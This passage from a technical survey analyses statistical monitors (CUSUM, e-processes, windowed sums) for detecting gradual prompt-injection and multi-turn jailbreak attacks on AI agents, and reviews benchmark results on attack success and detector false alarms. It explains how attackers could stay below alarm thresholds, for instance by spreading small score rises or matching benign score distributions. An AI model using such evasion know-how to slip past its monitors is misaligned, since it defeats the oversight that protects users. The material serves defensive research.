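A windowed statistic, which adds up only the latest scores, is less sensitive to such gaps. The alternating attack raises the sum of the last 100 scores by 25, or 2.5 standard deviations, however the attacker arranges the 50 manipulated steps within the window. But ten manipulated steps in an otherwise benign window raise it by only half a standard deviation, so the operator has to guess how long an attack will last. Overlapping windows also share most of their data, so their scores are dependent even if the raw observations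 are independent. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) accumulates scores computed from windows, so its error bounds must allow for up to *g* times the variance when windows are *g* steps long.

Short attacks may end before a detector catches them. In Itkin's data, an invented passage lasted 11 tokens on average. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the passages they caught, and at an average run length of only 100 tokens they caught fewer than a third of the passages.

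### Changes of unknown size and shape

An attacker who raises scores by only 0.2 stays below the example's baseline of 0.25, so the total still drifts down and the alarm sounds only after a chance run of high scores. At a threshold of 9.2, this takes about 690 steps on average. A CUSUM tuned to a rise of 0.2, with the same average run length, would take about 320.

An operator who doesn't know the size of the rise can run the test for several sizes and average the likelihood ratios. With ten sizes, this mixture needs at most log 10, or 2.3, more nats of evidence than a test tuned to the best of the ten, which is about 18 more steps at a rise of 0.5. The delay is modest, and the mixture protects against an attacker who stays just below a single baseline.

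A mixture over sizes won't help if the model assumes distributions of the wrong shape. Itkin fitted normal distributions to 33 features of each token, and the resulting CUSUM had a delay of 41 tokens. A simple classifier that judged each token separately had a delay of 31, and a recurrent network that learned how to accumulate evidence had a delay of 11 to 13. Most of the network's improvement over the simple classifier came from scoring each token better, and only about a quarter came from accumulation.

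Itkin also calculates a theoretical minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. That number is doubtful because it relies on the same normal distributions that made the first CUSUM perform badly. His more general result is firmer: a running score loses some of the available evidence per step unless it is built from the log-likelihood ratio or a shifted or scaled version of it. Yan and colleagues cite Moustakides's proof that CUSUM is optimal, but the proof covers their monitor only if the log-odds they accumulate match the log-likelihood ratio.

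### When manipulation leaves no trace in the scores

Let P<sub>0</sub> be the joint distribution of all the scores in a benign run, and P<sub>1</sub> their joint distribution under attack. Any monitor of these scores raises an alarm for some set A of score sequences. Its false-alarm rate per trajectory is P<sub>0</sub>(A), and its detection rate is P<sub>1</sub>(A). If P<sub>0</sub> and P<sub>1</sub> are the same, these two rates are equal for every A. A monitor that flags 1% of benign runs then flags 1% of attacks, whether it uses CUSUM, an e-process or a neural network.

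Sadhuka and colleagues also note in a footnote that no test of such scores beats random guessing. Running scores can therefore enlarge an existing margin but can't create one, as the title of Corll's paper, *Amplify, Don't Create*, describes.

The condition requires an attacker to match the joint distribution of benign scores across steps. Matching the average or even the full distribution at each step isn't enough. If benign scores come in random order but manipulated pages produce high scores in clusters, a monitor can use the clustering to detect the attack. The result covers only what a monitor computes from the scores, so a judge that reads the text, or a record of where the data went, may still reveal the attack.

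### The square-root limit on slow influence

If manipulation does raise the scores, the normal model gives a limit on how much influence can pass. Suppose the attacker raises the score of step t by δ<sub>t</sub>, measured in standard deviations of the benign scores, and let Δ be the sum of these rises over n steps. An ideal monitor, tuned to the exact rise at every step, would gain δ<sub>t</sub>²/2 nats at step t on average. For a given total Δ, the attacker gives away the least evidence by spreading the influence evenly, with a rise of Δ/n at each step. The total evidence is then

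n × (Δ/n)² / 2 = Δ² / (2n).

This reaches a threshold h when

Δ = √(2hn).

For h = 9.2 and n = 200, an attacker can exert about 61 units of total influence, or 0.30 per step, before the average evidence is enough for an alarm. This limit grows with the square root of n, so four times as many steps allow only twice as much influence.

A single-step threshold offers no such protection. If the threshold is 3.72 and no alarm is raised, we know only that each score was below 3.72, so the largest total that can go undetected grows in proportion to n.

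| Steps | Limit with accumulated evidence | Same limit, per step | Largest total score under a single-step threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 0.96 | 74 |
| 200 | 61 | 0.30 | 744 |
| 2,000 | 192 | 0.10 | 7,440 |

Random variation would usually set off the single-step alarm long before an attacker reached the totals in the last column. But an attacker who raises all 200 scores by 0.5 transfers 100 units and has an 88% chance of not setting off that alarm. A running score tuned to that increase would accumulate 25 nats on average, far above its threshold of 9.2, and would miss very few such runs.

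The operator can conclude from this limit that if the monitor raised no alarm in 200 steps, the total influence was probably not much above 61. The limit is approximate because the sum of 200 scores has a standard deviation of 14. A lucky attacker may get somewhat more through, while one who aims for exactly 61 is still caught at least half the time. Using a mixture to cover ten possible sizes raises the limit to about 68. The limit is weakest on short runs, where an attacker can raise every score by almost a full standard deviation.

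A better statistical test can't remove the square-root scaling. If the attacker spreads 14 units over 200 steps, the best possible test of those scores catches only 9% of such attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1% per trajectory, even when the operator knows how much the scores rise.

The theory assumes that harm is proportional to the shift in score, which is a strong assumption. The shopping agent buys one shirt, and influence far below the limit may be enough to change its choice. A fragment of an instruction to copy passwords may barely raise the score and still do great damage. The limit is most informative when each unit of influence does a similar amount of harm, as might happen if an agent made hundreds of small purchases.

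### An adversary who knows the false-alarm limit

In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) study an attacker who knows γ, the average run length that the operator requires. The attacker chooses a constant rise μ based on γ. Damage is μ multiplied by the average detection delay, so this theory too assumes that harm is proportional to the shift. The attacker counts as covert if the delay grows in proportion to γ, which means a real alarm takes about as long to arrive as a false one.

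They prove that an attacker achieves this by letting μ shrink at least as fast as 1/√γ. If μ equals 1/√γ, the average delay is about 0.56γ. Lorden's formula, in which the delay grows only with log γ, no longer applies, because it assumes the rise stays fixed while γ increases. Total damage is greatest when μ is of order 1/√γ, and this maximum grows in proportion to √γ. Fainter manipulation lasts longer but does less damage in total.

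For an average run length of 10,000 steps, the exact formulas give a maximum damage of about 77 units, which a perfectly stealthy attacker reaches by raising scores by 0.033 for about 2,330 steps. A cruder attacker who raises them by 0.5 gets about 25 units in 49 steps. The stealthy attack therefore does about three times the damage but takes almost 50 times as long. In a 200-step trajectory it would transfer fewer than 7 units, so it threatens long-lived agents more than agents doing short tasks such as shopping.

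In the theory, stricter limits on false alarms also allow more damage. Requiring false alarms to be 100 times rarer raises the maximum damage tenfold.

In their 2026 paper, Ramtin and colleagues extend the result from continuous observation to separate steps, for normal and exponential scores. They also cover attackers who change the variance instead of the mean. In both papers, the scores are independent and CUSUM is tuned to the exact change the attacker chose, which favors the operator. The attacker can't adjust the manipulation to the monitor's current total.

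### Limiting violations across many tasks

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) allows the attacker to do this. Its monitor counts violations across tasks instead of adding up suspicion scores within one task. Each task either ends in a recorded violation or doesn't, and the operator registers a reference rate p<sub>0</sub> that ordinary operation shouldn't exceed.

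Ruling out a small increase in this rate takes many trials. With a reference rate of 0.45, ruling out an increase of 0.01 takes about 22,942 trials on average, if the test must pass a system at the reference rate 95% of the time and one at the higher rate at most 0.625% of the time. Singh's experiments allotted 40. The number of trials scales with the inverse square of the increase, so ruling out an increase of 0.10 would take about 230. Singh also proves that a one-off certification can't limit later harm from an attacker who behaves like an unattacked system until the certification is over.

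Singh therefore keeps monitoring after deployment and permanently revokes the agent's access at the first alarm. For a deployment of H tasks, the monitor averages H likelihood ratios, each for a different violation rate above p<sub>0</sub>, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most α as long as the violation rate in ordinary operation never exceeds p<sub>0</sub>, given everything so far. This holds even if the tasks aren't independent.

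The bound on harm holds for every sequence of outcomes, even if the attacker can read the monitor's current value. For H of at least 8, the number of violations exceeds p<sub>0</sub> times the number of tasks run by no more than

√(½H (log(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p<sub>0</sub>) / (4p<sub>0</sub>).

This is again a square-root limit, apart from the logarithm. For 100 tasks, a reference rate of 0.225 and α = 0.05, it comes to 21.57 excess violations. The best possible attacker gets 13.73 on average, by exact calculation.

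A monitor tuned to one alternative rate lacks this protection. If it tests a null violation rate of 0.225 against an alternative of 0.88, each violation adds 1.36 to the logarithm of the evidence and each clean task subtracts 1.87, so the evidence falls on average unless violations occur in more than about 58% of tasks. An attacker who stays below that rate has a good chance of never setting off the alarm, and the number of excess violations grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Over 100 tasks, the best attacker gets 35.22 excess violations on average, more than twice as many as under the mixture.

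Singh tested both monitors on AgentDojo, a simulated environment for prompt-injection attacks, against a controller with access to the monitor's rule and current value. Across 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, the mixture monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment, and the single-alternative monitor reduced them to 4.71. Neither raised a false alarm in 48 deployments without an active attack.

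Much of the reduction in violations came from ending runs early. The mixture monitor revoked access in 45 of the 48 deployments, and the average number of tasks run fell from 24.00 to 12.21. At the unmonitored rate of one violation per two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so the shorter runs account for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The rest may reflect an attacker holding back to avoid the alarm. The violation count also excludes the disruption to a user whose agent stops halfway through the day's banking.

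The guarantee requires trustworthy records of violations and a sensible reference rate. If the operator registers a reference rate of 0.225 but the agent's normal rate is 0.10, an attacker can add 12.5 violations per 100 tasks before any count as excess. The monitor acts only after violations have occurred, which is too late if a single one is irreversible. Someone also has to recognize each violation, which might never happen with the $49.99 shirt.

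## Experiments on spread-out attacks and per-step classifiers

Running scores are useful only if attackers gain something by spreading their influence over many steps and per-step classifiers miss that spread-out influence. Researchers have tested both conditions with attacks they built themselves, and the evidence on each is mixed.

### AgentLAB's five families of attack

The broadest test is AgentLAB, the February 2026 benchmark that the T-shirt example comes from. Jiang and colleagues collected 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments, including a web shop and an office workspace with email, a calendar and cloud storage. To confirm that the tasks were malicious, they checked that GPT-5.1 consistently refused them. In two of the five families of tasks, the attacker is the user. In the other three, the attacker controls only material that the agent reads.

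- *Intent hijacking*: over several turns, the user talks the agent into a task that it would refuse as a direct request.
- *Tool chaining*: the user breaks a malicious task into tool calls that each look harmless.
- *Objective drifting*: text in the environment gradually shifts the agent's goal, as in the T-shirt case.
- *Task injection*: text in the environment adds an unwanted task to the user's own and links the two with plausible intermediate steps.
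- *Memory poisoning*: planted text enters the agent's long-term memory as a false user preference, which a later task retrieves. This is closer to a delayed trigger than to spread-out manipulation.

A group of language models planned each attack, wrote the text and revised it after seeing how the agent responded. The limit was 5 to 20 turns, depending on the family. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the attack fully achieved its goal.

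| Attack | Qwen-3 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 78.1 | 53.3 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 46.2 | 27.2 |
| Tool chaining | 96.3 | 90.4 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 73.3 |
| Objective drifting | 92.2 | 67.4 | 79.2 | 73.7 | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| Task injection | 93.1 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 21.5 | 43.1 | 0.0 |
| Memory poisoning | 48.0 | 34.6 | 63.3 | 51.3 | 67.3 | 38.8 |
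| Mean of the five | 81.5 | 66.5 | 78.1 | 60.2 | 53.7 | 28.9 |

The paper reports an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but the mean of its rates for the five attack families is 60.2%. The reported figure matches the mean without task injection, the family GPT-5.1 resisted best, so the calculation probably left that family out.

Attack success depends at least as much on the model as on the type of attack. Objective drifting succeeded in 92.2% of cases on Qwen-3 but only 5.3% on Claude 4.5. Resistance to one type of attack also doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. GPT-5.1 mostly withstood task injection, but objective drifting succeeded against it in 73.7% of cases, while Gemini 3 was more vulnerable to injection than to drifting. Tool chaining was the only attack that succeeded in most cases on every model. *ROPE* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, reran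 AgentLAB's task-injection cases on three other models without any defense. The attacks succeeded in 71.0% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, 69.8% on Qwen3-235B and 28.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These attacks are short by the standards of sequential detection. Successful attacks on Qwen-3 took an average of 4.6 turns for intent hijacking and 8.5 for tool chaining. A turn can add several steps to the record, but the attacker writes only one of them. In the normal-score example, CUSUM needs about 15 manipulated steps when each scores one standard deviation above benign steps, so an attack of this length would typically end before CUSUM raised an alarm.

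Most other test collections contain even shorter trajectories. *AgentDoG2* (2026), which presents a family of guard models, compares six earlier collections of agent trajectories, whose averages range from 1.5 to 6.9 tool calls per trajectory. Its new collection averages 49. Researchers have therefore learned a good deal from experiments about influence spread over five or ten steps, but very little about influence spread over a hundred.

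### Whether splitting helps the attacker

AgentLAB compares long attacks with one-shot attacks only for task injection. The one-shot attack was a ready-made message telling the agent to put the attacker's task ahead of the user's. Replacing it with the long attack raised the success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1, from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o and from 81.9% to 93.1% on Qwen-3. The largest gain, 36 percentage points, was on Llama. The rate barely changed on Gemini 3 (41.0% to 43.1%), and neither attack succeeded on Claude 4.5.

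Jiang and colleagues conclude that gradual diversion works better than direct injection, but their two attackers differed in more than pacing. The gradual attacker could use the agent's tool calls and reasoning, and could rewrite its text over up to five rounds, while the one-shot attack used fixed wording. In CAISI's tests, repeated attempts alone added 23 points to the average success rate, more than the gap between AgentLAB's two attacks on every model except Llama. Extra attempts and better wording could therefore explain much of the difference.

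Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of turns and the number of revisions separately. Task injection on GPT-4o succeeded 0% of the time with zero turns and about 80% with five, while extra revisions brought smaller gains. The researchers infer that turns matter more, but the curve is weak evidence for this. With zero turns there is no attack, and a plan that stops halfway can't reach its goal, so success would rise with the number of turns even if a single well-written message worked just as well.

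*Divide and Inject*, from September 2026, made a fairer comparison by using the same adaptive search to revise two versions of each attack, one with the malicious instruction split into fragments and one with it intact. Across seven models, the fragments succeeded in 61.4% of cases and the intact instruction in 32.8%. The fragments did better on all seven, by about 62 percentage points on Qwen-3.6-27B but by only 1 point on GPT-4.1.

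Extra attempts can't explain that gap, so splitting does seem to help this kind of attack. It doesn't help by itself, though, since an earlier fragment attack without the adaptive search succeeded only 5.1% of the time. The advantage also depends on which attack the fragments are compared with. On Ministral-3-14B, a different search method succeeded 84.0% of the time, against 61.7% for the fragments.

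The agents also finished the user's original task in 49.4% of the attacked runs, so a finished task is little evidence that the run was clean.

By contrast, spread-out attacks succeeded less often than direct requests in a test of chemistry and materials research agents. Yao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, rebuilt AgentLAB's five attack families for these agents and counted an attack as successful if the agent released a complete hazardous procedure. The spread-out attacks succeeded in 331 of 1,344 runs (24.6%), compared with 111 of 384 (28.9%) for a single direct request.

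The overall comparison is uneven because some attack families ran only in the more elaborate environments. Intent hijacking and the direct request are easier to compare, since both ran in all four environments with the same number of cases. Intent hijacking, which persuades the agent gradually, succeeded in 18.2% of its cases, a lower rate than the direct request.

The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. AgentLAB used tasks that GPT-5.1 refused outright, so an attacker had much to gain from a gradual approach. In the chemistry tests, a direct request already worked more than a quarter of the time, and a longer conversation gave the agent more chances to refuse or stray from the task.

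*AgentCanary* (2026), a security test of agents in working software environments, reports that many agents handle isolated unsafe instructions far better than attacks that build up over several sessions. But the gradual and isolated attacks pursue different tasks, so part of the gap may come from harder tasks rather than slower manipulation.

### The repeated-tries objection

A more general doubt comes from research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot into a harmful answer. An attacker who sends ten messages has ten chances, and may succeed because one of them happened to work. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, attributes to Yang and colleagues the finding that multi-turn jailbreaks are roughly equivalent to repeated single-turn ones. In their model, the success rate after *k* attempts is

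S(k) = A − B e<sup>−ck</sup>,

where A is a ceiling, B is the distance from the ceiling at the start, and c sets how quickly further attempts close it. Success climbs quickly at first and then levels off. A success rate that rises with the number of turns is therefore what one would expect from repeated attempts alone, with no influence carrying over from one message to the next.

If the objection is right, a monitor should look for repeated attempts at the same goal in new wording. A detector built to notice gradual escalation could miss an attacker who keeps rewording the same request without escalating it.

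*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an attack's success depends on the number of tries. It ran five multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests, first with each method's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model, then with at most 10 exchanges and no restarts. On GPT-5, the success rate of X-Teaming fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, while that of Crescendo, which steers a conversation step by step toward the harmful request, hardly changed (24.1% and 24.8%). AgentLAB modeled its intent hijacking on X-Teaming, so some of its success with those attacks may also come from repeated tries.

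The objection therefore applies much more to X-Teaming than to Crescendo. Zhang and colleagues didn't include a single-turn attack with an equal budget, so they didn't test the claimed equivalence.

Measured success rates depended heavily on how success was judged. When three automated judges had to agree that an answer was harmful, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 56.6% to 37.7%, and the rate for a method called Foot-In-The-Door fell from 71.1% to 12.0%. A difference of 10 or 20 percentage points between attacks from separate papers may therefore reflect differences in judging.

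*MultiBreak* (2026) offers evidence against the objection. It allowed one attempt at each attack and found that multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single adversarial prompts with the same harmful goals. However, one attempt at a six-turn conversation still gives the attacker six messages.

An experiment in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) helps separate the messages an attack needs from those the attacker used while searching for it. The researchers took successful conversations, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote fresh replies. They then looked for the shortest ending that achieved as much as the full attack. For 111 successful five-turn attacks, that ending contained about half of the attacker's messages on average. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks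 needed only the last message.

Much of a multi-turn attack is therefore trial and error, which leaves messages in the record that the final result didn't need. The rest seems to depend on build-up, since most longer attacks still needed more than one message. This is a problem for running scores because an attacker who can rehearse elsewhere may send only the second half of the conversation, leaving a monitor half as many steps in which to gather evidence.

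Old messages can even hinder the attacker. On GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming succeeded in 13.8% of cases within five turns. Continuing the failed conversations for five more turns raised the rate to 22.0%, but returning them to their most promising point with a shortened history raised it to 33.9%.

Most of this research concerns chatbots, where the attacker is the user and reads every reply. An attacker who plants text on a web page usually can't watch the agent and try again during the same run, but can rehearse on a similar agent beforehand. *Divide and Inject* allowed up to 129 practice runs for each attack. An operator would see only the version that worked in rehearsal.

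### Results on newer models

AgentLAB tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its figures are not current success rates. GPT-5.6 Luna is much more resistant in the tests that include it. In *Divide and Inject*, the fragmented instruction succeeded against Luna in 7 of 81 cases (8.6%), and the intact instruction in 1 of 81. When the fragments arrived in separate tool outputs, no attacks on Luna succeeded, compared with up to 77.8% on GPT-5.1.

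Other recent models did worse. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, five turns of X-Teaming succeeded in 46.5% of cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash, 23.9% on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 80.5% on the older Llama-3.3-70B. Newer models tend to be harder to manipulate, but they differ enough that an operator can't infer one model's resistance from another's.

### What the classifiers caught

Jiang and colleagues tested a per-step classifier on each family. For attacks by the user, they used Llama Guard, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, to check prompts. For attacks through the environment, they used a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned to spot malicious instructions in tool results. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without and with the classifier.

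| Attack | Classifier | On Qwen-3 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | Llama Guard | 78.1 → 73.3 | 56 → 53 |
| Tool chaining | Llama Guard | 96.3 → 48.2 | 91 → 54 |
| Objective drifting | DeBERTa | 92.2 → 25.3 | 56 → 15 |
| Task injection | DeBERTa | 93.1 → 6.9 | 54 → 12 |
| Memory poisoning | DeBERTa | 48.0 → 41.2 | 51 → 38 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defenses against one-shot attacks don't carry over reliably to long ones. This fits their results on intent hijacking, where Llama Guard made almost no difference. But it understates how well a classifier that looked at one tool result at a time worked against objective drifting and task injection, where it stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The other defense they tried against objective drifting was to repeat the user's request to the agent in every round,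 and with it, attacks on Qwen-3 still succeeded 69.0% of the time.

The individual pieces of the attacks were evidently less harmless than the label "long-horizon" suggests. Some of the drifting text openly contradicted the user's instruction to save money. In the paper's example of tool chaining, one of the four supposedly innocent requests contained plainly dangerous instructions under a harmless description, which a classifier could catch without remembering earlier steps.

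Splitting an attack can also work against the attacker. If an attack needs five planted texts and the classifier flags each with a probability of 40%, independently of the others, the chance that all five get through is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%. With the DeBERTa classifier, task injection on Qwen-3 fell to about 7% of its original rate. Even a fairly weak classifier could produce such a result if losing any one piece ruins the attack. A persuasion campaign is harder to stop this way because the agent may still drift after the classifier has removed two of ten slanted pages.

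The attackers were also trying to influence the agent and had little pressure to evade a classifier. The exception was memory poisoning, where a language model scored the planted text on how well it would escape notice, and the attacker could use only text that scored high enough. The DeBERTa classifier also helped least against memory poisoning, cutting average attack success only from 51% to 38%. Writing for stealth would be expected to have this effect, but memory poisoning differs from the other attack families in several ways, so the screening may not be the cause. An attacker who knows about the classifier would write for stealth in every family.

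Classifiers did worse in two other tests. Yao and colleagues applied an injection detector to objective drifting, task injection and memory poisoning in their chemistry environment, and the attacks' success rate fell only from 25.9% to 19.1%. Corll scored each turn of a conversation by searching for suspicious phrases, and this method caught none of the attacks in two collections written in deliberately innocuous language. Adding up the scores across turns couldn't have helped, because the attacks didn't raise the score of any turn.

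### The missing false-alarm rates

AgentLAB reports success rates in its defense results but not false-alarm rates. A classifier that flagged every tool result would also have stopped nearly all the environment attacks, but it would have prevented the agent from doing its work.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measures how often fifteen injection detectors flag benign tool outputs. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, which produced 339 outputs known to be benign. ProtectAI v2, a DeBERTa detector, flagged 30.1% of them. Although the tasks average only three or four outputs each, halting a task at that detector's first alarm would stop 69.1% of them. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password change.

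AgentLAB's classifier may be better than these two, since detectors of the same type vary widely. But its large reductions in attack success aren't evidence of useful detection until someone measures how it affects clean runs.

The older detectors catch few injections when their thresholds are raised to reduce false alarms. When Liu set the threshold so that only 1% of benign outputs caused an alarm, ProtectAI v2 caught 0.5% of the injections in AgentDojo and PIGuard caught 2.1%. Horizon-Labs, a detector from 2026, caught 82.2% at the same false-positive rate, and at its default threshold it flagged none of the 339 benign outputs. A detector can therefore combine a low false-alarm rate with high detection, at least for the complete, ready-made injections in this test. Nobody has yet shown the same for slanted product pages or fragments of an instruction.

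Liu's results also give a reason to expect detectors to struggle with gradual persuasion. PIGuard caught 2.1% of injections in AgentDojo but 95.1% in another benchmark at the same false-positive rate. Its training data included full inputs from the second benchmark. Liu concludes that detectors work on text whose form resembles their training data. Gradual persuasion resembles advertising more than it resembles a typical injection, so a detector's score on ordinary injections is a poor predictor of how well it would detect gradual persuasion.

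### Adding the earlier turns

A simple way to give a per-step classifier some memory is to show it the earlier messages along with the current one. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested this with a detector called JDPI. JDPI converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checks whether that list is closer to those of typical harmful examples or typical benign ones.

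The test set contained 568 harmful conversations and 328 benign ones. Each harmful conversation spread an instruction over several user turns and disguised it with a word-substitution cipher. Qiu and Li replayed each conversation turn by turn and counted it as flagged if the detector raised an alarm at any point, so false alarms are measured per conversation.

| What JDPI read | False alarms on benign conversations | Missed harmful conversations |
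|---|---|---|
| Current turn only | 51.2% | 6.3% |
| All user turns so far | 22.0% | 4.2% |
| The complete prompt, once | 11.0% | 9.9% |

When the detector was given the earlier turns, its false alarms fell from 168 to 72 of the 328 benign conversations, and it also missed fewer attacks. Changing the threshold alone usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the earlier turns seem to have supplied useful information.

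Part of the gain may arise because added context makes the input more like the text used to tune the classifier. Qiu and Li chose the detector's threshold on complete prompts, and a history of several turns looks more like a complete prompt than a single turn does. The comparison classifier shows how much performance can change between complete prompts and a turn-by-turn replay. It raised false alarms on 10.7% of complete benign prompts, but in the replay it flagged every conversation, with or without the history.

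JDPI's false-alarm rate was still twice as high when it checked the growing history at every turn as when it checked the whole prompt once. Nearly half of the benign conversations used harmful vocabulary for a harmless goal, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms. But a rate of 22% would interrupt more than one in five benign conversations. A cipher is also an unusual disguise, and it leaves traces that polite, gradual persuasion wouldn't.

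## Tests of running scores on recorded conversations and trajectories

Most tests of running scores use replay. Researchers collect conversations or agent runs, label each one as an attack or benign, and feed them to a monitor one step at a time. The monitor's output doesn't change the recording, so steps 5 to 10 stay the same even if an alarm goes off at step 4. Every monitor therefore scores the same steps, and researchers can measure how well each one ranks attacks above benign runs, how early it raises an alarm, and how often it raises false alarms on the collected benign runs.

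Replaying recorded attacks can't show how an attacker would respond to the monitor, because whoever wrote the attacks didn't have to get past it. CAISI's tests showed that attacks written for a particular target can succeed far more often than ready-made ones. The measured false-alarm rate applies to real use only if the benign records resemble the operator's own traffic.

A monitor can score well on a test by picking up an accidental difference between the attacks and the benign conversations, such as their length. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) give an example in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. In the public collection CoSafe, all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one. Counting turns therefore separates them perfectly, and a score that combined three warning signs reached an AUC of 0.9999. When the same attacks were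 compared with benign conversations that also had three turns, the AUC fell to 0.083, meaning the score usually ranked benign conversations as more suspicious than attacks.

### Ten scores and three rules

Running scores differ in how they combine the evidence from individual steps. Suppose the shopping agent reads five neutral pages and then five slanted ones, and a classifier gives them the invented scores below. One monitor raises an alarm when the highest score so far reaches 0.50, and another does so when the average so far reaches 0.25. A third uses CUSUM with a baseline of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.40.

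| Step | Score | Highest so far | Average so far | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.157 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.148 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.190 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.207 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.229 | 0.28 |
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.236 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.248 | 0.43 |

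Only CUSUM raises an alarm, at step 10. The highest score stays well below 0.50, and the five neutral pages keep the average below 0.25. If the slanted pages came first, the average would pass 0.25 at the first step, but CUSUM would still need all five slanted pages to raise an alarm.

One harmless page with a score of 0.55 would trigger the highest-score rule but add only 0.30 to the CUSUM total. The scores and thresholds are both invented, so the table can't show which rule is best. To compare real monitors fairly, researchers have to set each one to the same false-alarm rate, which several of the tests below don't do.

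### CUSUM on the log-odds of risk

Yan and colleagues come closest to the textbook method. Their monitor, SafeDream, guards a chatbot built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B and scores each user turn before the chatbot replies. It reads the model's internal activations, from which a small network estimates a risk r<sub>t</sub> between 0 and 1. SafeDream converts this risk to log-odds, subtracts a baseline κ (the average log-odds in benign conversations) and accumulates the result:

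G<sub>t</sub> = max(0, G<sub>t−1</sub> + log[r<sub>t</sub> / (1 − r<sub>t</sub>)] − κ).

SafeDream raises the alarm when G<sub>t</sub> reaches a threshold A. When G<sub>t</sub> is in a zone just below A, a second network, which has learned how the activations change from turn to turn, simulates eight attack continuations and eight benign ones, each three turns long. If the attack continuations push the total much higher than the benign ones do, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

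Yan and colleagues tested it on three collections of jailbreak conversations. The largest, XGuard-Train, contains about 30,000 attacks averaging five turns, and GPT-4o wrote a benign conversation on the same topic for each attack. To measure delay, the researchers define the compliance point as the first turn at which at least two of three safety classifiers label the chatbot's reply harmful. The *lead* is how many turns before that point the alarm comes.

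On XGuard-Train, SafeDream caught 88.7% of attacks, on average 1.11 turns before the chatbot complied, and raised false alarms on 7.9% of benign conversations. WildGuard, a classifier that judges each turn separately, caught 72.6% and raised false alarms on 22.4%, and its alarms came on average half a turn after the chatbot complied. The strongest competitor, TARS, retrains the chatbot to resist attacks. Its false alarm rate was 5.9%, lower than SafeDream's, but its lead was only 0.38 turns. SafeDream had an advantage over WildGuard in this test because it was trained on conversations from the same collection, while WildGuard ran at its default setting.

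Yan and colleagues also removed parts of SafeDream to see what each contributes.

| Version | Attacks caught | False alarms per benign conversation | Average lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated continuations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| Simulated attacks only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |

The researchers conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. But the version without it also caught more attacks and caught them sooner, as one would expect from lowering a threshold. The detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by 80.8 percentage points with CUSUM and by 80.0 without it. To find out whether accumulation helps, the researchers would have to compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate.

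The simulated continuations seem to matter more, since the version without them was worse on all three measures. Its higher rate of false alarms is a little puzzling, because under SafeDream's rule checking the continuations can only add alarms, so removing that check should reduce false alarms. The rate probably rose because the risk network also trains on simulated conversations and gets worse without them.

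Many of the attacks in this test contained a conspicuous reply fairly early, despite their gradual build-up. When Yan and colleagues moved the compliance point to the first reply that any of the three classifiers flagged, SafeDream's average lead fell from +1.11 turns to −1.53. On average, then, at least one classifier had flagged a reply about a turn and a half before SafeDream raised its alarm. The researchers had also regenerated any benign conversation in which one of these classifiers flagged a turn. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first flag from any of the three would therefore have had no false alarms on this data, and its alarms would have come earlier than SafeDream's on average. That comparison is unfair because the same classifiers produced the labels.

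Some evidence suggests that SafeDream also uses how the conversation develops. Its AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.633 when the researchers shuffled the turns, and a version that treated each turn independently scored 0.517, barely better than guessing. However, a multi-agent attack program generated the attacks and GPT-4o generated the benign conversations, so the monitor may have partly learned to tell the two sources apart.

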